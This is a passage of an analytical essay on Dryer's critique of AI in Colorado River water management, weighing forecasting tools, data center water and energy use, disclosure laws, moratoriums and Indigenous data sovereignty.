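Federal managers are trying such tools as well. Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) describes a trial of the company's machine learning model, HydroForecast, for flood control, power generation and environmental flows. Machine learning already outperforms traditional methods at key federal reservoirs, according to Upstream Tech's *Where did the snow go?*, which cites reporting by the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The company sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough to check against later gauge records.

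Models trained on past flows are probably less reliable in extreme drought, because they have few examples of it to learn from. This matters now because 2026 is shaping up to be one of the Colorado River's worst years on record, according to AI-Radar's *The Colorado Crisis and the Role of Artificial Intelligence*.

Some recent progress in estimating the Colorado River basin's water didn't come from AI. Researchers led by Arizona State University added satellite measurements of water in soil and underground to a standard simulation of the basin, which significantly improved its estimates of total available water, according to ASU News' *ASU-led study sharpens Colorado River forecasts as Arizona faces deepening water cuts* (2026). Dryer writes in the 2022 introduction that digital projects move further and further from actual rivers, lakes and aquifers. This project moved closer to them by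 including underground water that streamflow figures had left out.

Spending on this research also looks small next to the flood of money Dryer describes. In August 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation announced $1.95 million for 17 internal projects, about $115,000 each on average. Only some of them concern AI, according to the bureau's *Reclamation FY26 Research Projects Tackle Colorado River Issues* (2026). These figures cover one program in one year, so they don't show how much governments spend on AI for water overall.

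Jenkins (2025) reports in *As #ColoradoRiver negotiations near a critical deadline* that federal managers tried for years to predict drought and climate change more accurately, then turned to a radically different approach. They now run millions of simulations to test reservoir strategies against many possible futures (Water Education Foundation, 2026).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that managers test two strategies in 1,000 simulated futures. Strategy A keeps a dam generating power in 900 of them but delivers a reservation's full water supply in only 500. Strategy B keeps the dam generating power in 800 and delivers the full water supply in 750. A manager who counts only power failures will choose A, but may well choose B after also counting the reservation's shortages.

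In the 2024 essay, Dryer describes algorithmic resource control as an anxious effort to get rid of uncertainty. This is a poor description of managers who plan for many futures because they can't predict which one will happen, though it fits a forecaster who promises one right answer. Dryer's question about who chooses the goals still applies, as the two strategies show. Dryer also blames "Monte Carlo methods", which run a model many times with random inputs, for making environmental impact statements less reliable, but doesn't compare statements that use these methods with statements that don't.

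Some water software may even spread power a little. RiverWare, which engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder first developed in the 1990s, lets states, cities and tribes run their own scenarios for the Colorado River. In *Modeling Colorado River's uncertain future* (2026), the university credits the software with increasing transparency and trust, though it is describing its own product. A tribe that can run the model can challenge a federal estimate but still can't choose the final plan.

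Better forecasts also do not settle the central dispute over who should go without water. Even a perfect forecast would show only exactly how far the river falls short of the amounts promised in the compact and the treaty with Mexico.

### Reform in 2023, refusal in 2024

In the 2023 collective's view, forecasting tools like these could be worth having if they worked and their designers respected the people who depend on the river. The collective's introduction mentions Climate Change AI, a network of researchers who study both the climate harm that machine learning causes and its possible uses in cutting emissions.

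In the 2024 essay, Dryer treats net zero as an "artificial ambition" and AI as part of an imperial system that people should reject. Evidence of better forecasts matters a great deal to the collective's position but hardly affects the essay's, because Dryer objects to the system that the forecasts serve.

The dates of the two publications don't establish that Dryer's views hardened between them. "No AI for the Colorado River" came out only months after the collective's guides, and the 2024 essay cites "Computing Net Zero" with approval. The collective's introduction may also record only what its eight authors could all accept. Dryer does not reject data work in general, and the 2024 essay praises the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which scrutinizes federal environmental data.

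Other groups have tried to use data science for the ends Dryer supports. The nonprofit DataKind (2023) looked for projects that could advance water justice in the Colorado River Basin and included an appendix on data sovereignty. Indigenous communities also use AI to detect illegal logging, track wildfires and monitor their lands, according to Grist's *Indigenous Leaders Warn AI Boom Repeats Patterns of Extraction*, but the data centers behind AI pose new threats to their territories.

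These uses complicate a blanket refusal of AI, because Dryer holds that Indigenous peoples should control their own water and data. If so, a tribe that wants an AI forecast of its river is entitled to one, and "No AI for the Colorado River" can only be advice to that tribe.

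## Resource use and the accountability Dryer asks for

An AI forecast of the Colorado River runs on servers that need electricity, water and minerals. Testing Dryer's claim that AI worsens climate change requires figures from other sources, and most of those cover data centers as a whole, which also handle email, banking and video.

### Electricity, minerals and labor

US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or 4.4% of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* cites International Energy Agency figures of 183 terawatt-hours for 2024 and about 426 for 2030. AI used only about 15% of data centers' electricity in the mid-2020s, but its use is growing fastest. In *The Power and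 Water Demand of Data Centers*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, Ren (2026) cites a forecast of up to 600 terawatt-hours in 2028 and attributes the demand almost entirely to AI. The two forecasts differ widely, but both show steep growth.

How much a data center warms the climate depends on the power plants that supply it. River Network's *AI is a risk to water* reports that Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, involves three gas plants. A data center that runs on new wind power adds far less carbon dioxide. A civil society statement published by the privacy group EPIC argues that AI tools also raise emissions by helping oil and gas companies extract more fuel. Dryer is right that AI causes emissions, but some uses of AI also cut them, and Dryer doesn't try to calculate whether AI raises emissions overall.

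Dryer makes even fewer measurable claims about minerals and labor. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2023 that computing relies on minerals that companies obtain under violent and exploitative conditions. That charge is serious, but much of the world's lithium and cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so AI's share of the damage is unclear. The case about labor depends less on totals, because someone who labels training data for very low pay has a complaint even if there are few such workers.

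### Water at the data center and at the power plant

Data centers use water on site, mainly for cooling, and indirectly, because many power plants consume water to generate electricity. In *Thirst for Data*, a 2026 University of Colorado law school review of state laws, Anderson and Stellato put on-site use at 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014. They put indirect use at about 211 billion gallons. Dividing both by the 176 terawatt-hours gives roughly 0.1 gallon on site and 1.2 gallons at the power plant for each kilowatt-hour.

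These averages show how a company could report using less water without saving any. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) explains that air-cooled chillers use no water but need more electricity than evaporative cooling. If an average data center stopped using water on site and its electricity use rose by about 8%, the power plants would consume as much water as it had saved. The company could accurately report zero gallons, but that number would leave out whoever shares a river with the power plant, which is close to what Dryer means by artifice. Wind and solar power would change the result because they need very little water.

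The table puts the main quantities into the units used for the Colorado.

| Water, per year | Billion gallons | Acre-feet |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, 2025 | 0.55 | about 1,700 |
| All US data centers, on site, 2023 | 17.4 | about 53,000 |
| All US data centers, on site, forecast for 2028 | 32.8 | about 101,000 |
| Diversion from Navajo Dam that students challenged in 1976 | about 108 | 330,000 |
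| Power plants supplying US data centers, 2023 | 211 | about 650,000 |
| Average Colorado River supply, from Walker's figures | about 4,170 | 12.8 million |

If every data center in the country had drawn its on-site water from the Colorado River in 2023, together they would have taken about 0.4% of the river's average supply. One irrigation project planned to divert six times as much. Generating the data centers' electricity used more water, about twice Nevada's share of the river, though most of those power plants are far from the basin.

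Figures for a single AI model can make water use sound larger than it is. In 2023 the AI Now Institute listed an estimate that training ChatGPT had used at least 700,000 liters of water, which is a little over half an acre-foot. The estimate is also a poor guide to current use, because developers now train much larger models and more than a billion people use them.

### Why a small share can matter locally

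Anderson and Stellato report that Google's data centers consumed 1,700 acre-feet of water in 2025 in The Dalles, a drought-prone town in eastern Oregon. That was nearly 40% of the city's water, though it would be a tiny share of the Colorado River's. A town has a fixed set of wells, pipes and water rights, so a low national average doesn't reduce the strain on its supply.

Public water systems supply about 97% of the water that US data centers use on site, so a new data center usually shares a system with households. It needs more cooling water on hot days, when households also tend to use more, and the utility must have enough capacity for the day of highest demand. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data center directly consumes as much water each day as 2,600 households. That may be manageable in a city of a million people, but it would nearly double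 demand in a town with 3,000 households.

Some of this water does come from the Colorado. The same review cites a count of 66 data centers finished or under construction in central Arizona, 47 of them in the service areas of the Tucson, Phoenix, Scottsdale and Mesa water systems. All four cities get a significant part of their supply from the river, so they have to meet the new demand while their deliveries from it are already shrinking.

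### Who controls the evidence

Dryer distrusts the usual ways of holding companies to account for their resource use, including counting carbon emissions. Dryer argues that the Global North has produced most of the emissions behind climate change and also controls how they are counted, and that reducing energy use to carbon leaves out the history of who suffered for it. The AI Now Institute (2023), in a report on labor and climate that Dryer did not write, shares the 2023 collective's doubt that measuring emissions is enough to cut them.

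But the 2024 essay also shows why somebody has to check the counts. Dryer cites an estimate that US and Israeli forces released over 250,000 tons of carbon dioxide in six months of the war in Gaza, and asks how such data could bring justice. Dryer describes these emissions as "nearing four percent on the global register". The world emits more than 35 billion tons a year, so the real share is less than a thousandth of one percent, and Dryer's figure is too high by a factor of several thousand. The question about justice doesn't depend on the percentage.

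Dryer objects to environmental impact statements because of who supplies the data. Dryer writes that a coal developer would have to complete a statement on its own project, and calls it absurd for energy and technology companies to provide the analysis that officials use to judge them. The law makes the federal agency responsible for the statement, but the agency often depends on the developer's information, and since 2023 federal law has allowed a project's sponsor to prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. The agency may also have a stake in the project. In 1981 farm workers in Clovis, New Mexico, challenged the Air Force's statement on its own MX missile system, arguing that the missiles would take too much water from a state already short of it.

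Algorithmic audits have a similar weakness when the company decides what an auditor may see. Auditors could find that a water-allocation program treats every customer alike without considering whether the utility should have promised the water to a data center.

Current disputes over data centers support Dryer on this point. Agreements between cities and data center operators may limit disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service, and utilities usually report a data center's water use combined with everyone else's. The federal government has never systematically assessed the industry's water use. River Network reports that in Louisiana, experts at the Alliance for Affordable Energy had to sign several confidentiality agreements to see the most basic information about Meta's project. So a resident who suspects that a data center is straining the town's water supply carries the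 burden of proof, in Robert Bullard's sense, while the company and the utility have the data needed to prove it.

### The 1976 student statement

Dryer's alternative comes from the National Indian Youth Council, a nationwide coalition founded in 1961 that fought for environmental justice through lawsuits and policy reports. As Dryer recounts in Logic, student members in Albuquerque wrote their own environmental impact statement for the Bureau of Indian Affairs in 1976.

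The students were responding to the Navajo Indian Irrigation Project, a plan to water farmland in northwestern New Mexico from the reservoir behind Navajo Dam. The dam holds back the San Juan River, a major tributary of the Colorado. According to Dryer, the state government had decided to divert 330,000 acre-feet of water without properly explaining why, and the students saw this as one of countless water decisions officials made without strong Native oversight.

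The students supported irrigation in principle. Dryer quotes a remark that John Redhouse, a founding member of the council, made in another context: "we're not anti-development, we're just anti-exploitation." The students feared that a project meant to benefit Navajo farmers would weaken Navajo self-government if outsiders ran it.

In their statement, they recounted how the doctrine of beneficial use had eroded Native water rights since at least the early twentieth century, and how officials had used data to dismiss Native claims. They questioned the hydrological figures behind the diversion. They also objected to the influence of corporate agriculture, and to recent changes in the Navajo Council that they thought made it harder to escape US control of resources.

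They proposed small family farms and local Navajo food cooperatives in place of dependence on agribusiness. They also demanded transparency and power in the decision, including a voice within the council. Dryer connects these demands to Indigenous data sovereignty. For a river, that could mean a tribe decides where to put the gauges, who sees the readings, and whether a dry decade is a reason to cut its own supply or someone else's.

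Dryer doesn't specify whether the students thought 330,000 acre-feet was too much, too little or simply unjustified. Congress allowed an average diversion of 508,000 acre-feet a year when it authorized the project in 1962, so the lower number may have meant less water for Navajo farms than Congress had promised. Dryer also doesn't report how the Bureau responded or whether the diversion changed. Federal agencies have to consider outside comments on an impact statement but don't have to accept them, so writing a rival analysis gave the students no authority over the water.

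### Can regulators do without the counts?

A regulator who wants to limit a data center's water use has to know how much water it uses. Next 10's *Data Centers Expanding into Water-Stressed, Vulnerable Communities Across California* quotes Stewart-Frey on a May 2026 report: "We can't manage what we cannot measure." If Dryer rejected all counting, this would be close to a decisive objection.

The student statement suggests a reply, because the students used evidence, including criticism of the official hydrology, but chose the questions and controlled the analysis themselves. The 2024 essay also quotes the novelist Toni Morrison's advice to scholars to bear down on statistics and "make them give up the life they're hiding". On this reading, Dryer objects to evidence that only the developer controls, and a community could use the same meter readings for its own purposes.

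The reply is limited, because Dryer doesn't describe the students taking their own measurements. They could question figures that officials had used. People living near a data center may have no figures to question, because they can't see the company's meter readings unless a law or a court makes someone publish them. In The Dalles, the argument over Google's 40% followed newly public reports of the town's data center water use. Dryer's model therefore needs compulsory disclosure first, even though disclosure doesn't give anyone the power to refuse.

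### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 provide

The federal government is mostly moving away from what Dryer asks for. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered agencies to streamline environmental and water permits for data centers, and in June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would not set national standards for them, according to Anderson and Stellato. The Supreme Court had already narrowed environmental review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it told judges to defer to agencies on what an impact statement covers. A pending House bill, H.R. 8037, would go further by preventing courts from canceling a data center's permit even if they found that its environmental review had broken the law. They could only send the matter back to the agency.

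Many data centers never go through this process. A company that builds on private land and buys city water may not need a major federal decision, and without one there is no federal impact statement for students or anyone else to respond to.

States have done more, starting with disclosure. Utah now requires the operator of a new large data center to report its expected water withdrawals before construction and its actual withdrawals once running. The state must publish the numbers for each site separately, so a company cannot hide one site's heavy use in a total. But the fine for failing to file a complete report is at most $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is negligible for a large technology company. A bill in South Carolina would allow fines of up to $10,000 a day for a late report. Virginia, as Privette notes, instead requires utilities that supply data centers to report the water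 use, so the public depends less on the company.

Most of these laws leave out the water that power plants use. A pending California bill would make operators report it along with their on-site use, under penalty of perjury.

Other states set conditions for permits, at very different thresholds. Florida requires a water conservation plan when a large data center applies to use at least 100,000 gallons a day, about 36.5 million gallons a year. Minnesota's special conditions begin above 100 million gallons a year. Idaho's new law declares that data centers' water use conflicts with the public interest under prior appropriation. The law may have a limited effect, because many data centers buy water that a city already has the right to use.

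People who share little of Dryer's politics also support disclosure. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends standardized reports for each facility and reviews of large projects' effects on their watersheds, but opposes federal mandates. The reporting rules alone would not prevent a data center from taking water that its neighbors want to keep.

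Local moratoriums come closer to refusal. Jamie Jeffrey, the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, describes the town's five-year ban on AI data centers in the opinion article *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (2026). The Memphis city council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day one. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Boise approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November 2026, although no company had applied to build one. By November 4, voters around the country had decided 47 local measures on data centers that year, and 46 results favored tighter controls.

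During a moratorium, residents don't have to prove that a particular project will drain their wells, because nobody may build until the city has decided on its rules. But most moratoriums are temporary, and a company can try another town. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the votes to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. That history fits Dryer's account of environmental justice, but there is no evidence that Dryer's work influenced the votes or the state laws.

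Dryer could address European legislators directly at the Greens/EFA webinar of February 2021. The other speakers were Fieke Jansen of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab and Chris Adams of the Green Web Foundation, and the program included a discussion of what rules a digital and green transition would need. Nothing connects the webinar to the environmental provisions later proposed and adopted for the EU's AI Act. Oeko-Institut's *Ecological alignment of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) judged the European Parliament's proposed provisions feasible. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy use, mainly for regulators to see on request, but it does not require the same for water. Appraise Network's *Twin transition* (2024) criticized the law for overlooking the green transition.

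### Demands without an institution

The demand to relieve communities of the burden of proof is the easiest to turn into law. Florida requires a large data center to show that its water use won't interfere with existing legal uses, and officials must hold a hearing before approving the permit. A pending Tennessee bill would require proof that a data center won't harm residential water supplies. Both measures still leave the decision to a state body and rely on the applicant for much of the evidence.

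Tribes have no comparable mechanism for oversight. The Utah, Minnesota and Florida provisions that Anderson and Stellato quote give tribal governments no vote. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation has opposed a data center beside its reservation in western New York, and some residents of The Dalles depend on the water for fishing under treaty rights. Because these sites are outside the reservations, a tribe can object or sue but can't veto a project. Dryer doesn't specify how far a tribe's authority should extend beyond its land, or how large a project must be before a tribe could stop it.

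Control of data raises similar problems. A satellite that measures water across the Colorado basin collects data about Navajo territory and Denver's suburbs in the same pass. Dryer doesn't explain whether the Navajo Nation could withhold its share of the data, who would settle a dispute with another tribe over a shared aquifer, or what penalty a company would face for using the data anyway. The call to keep AI off the Colorado also has no stated scope. It might cover only programs that allocate water, or it might extend to a forecast that a city buys or a data center in Phoenix that cools its servers with river water.

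Someone has to decide who speaks for the people affected, even on the reservation. The 1976 students criticized the Navajo Council as well as the state of New Mexico, so giving the council a veto over the diversion would have met only part of their demand.
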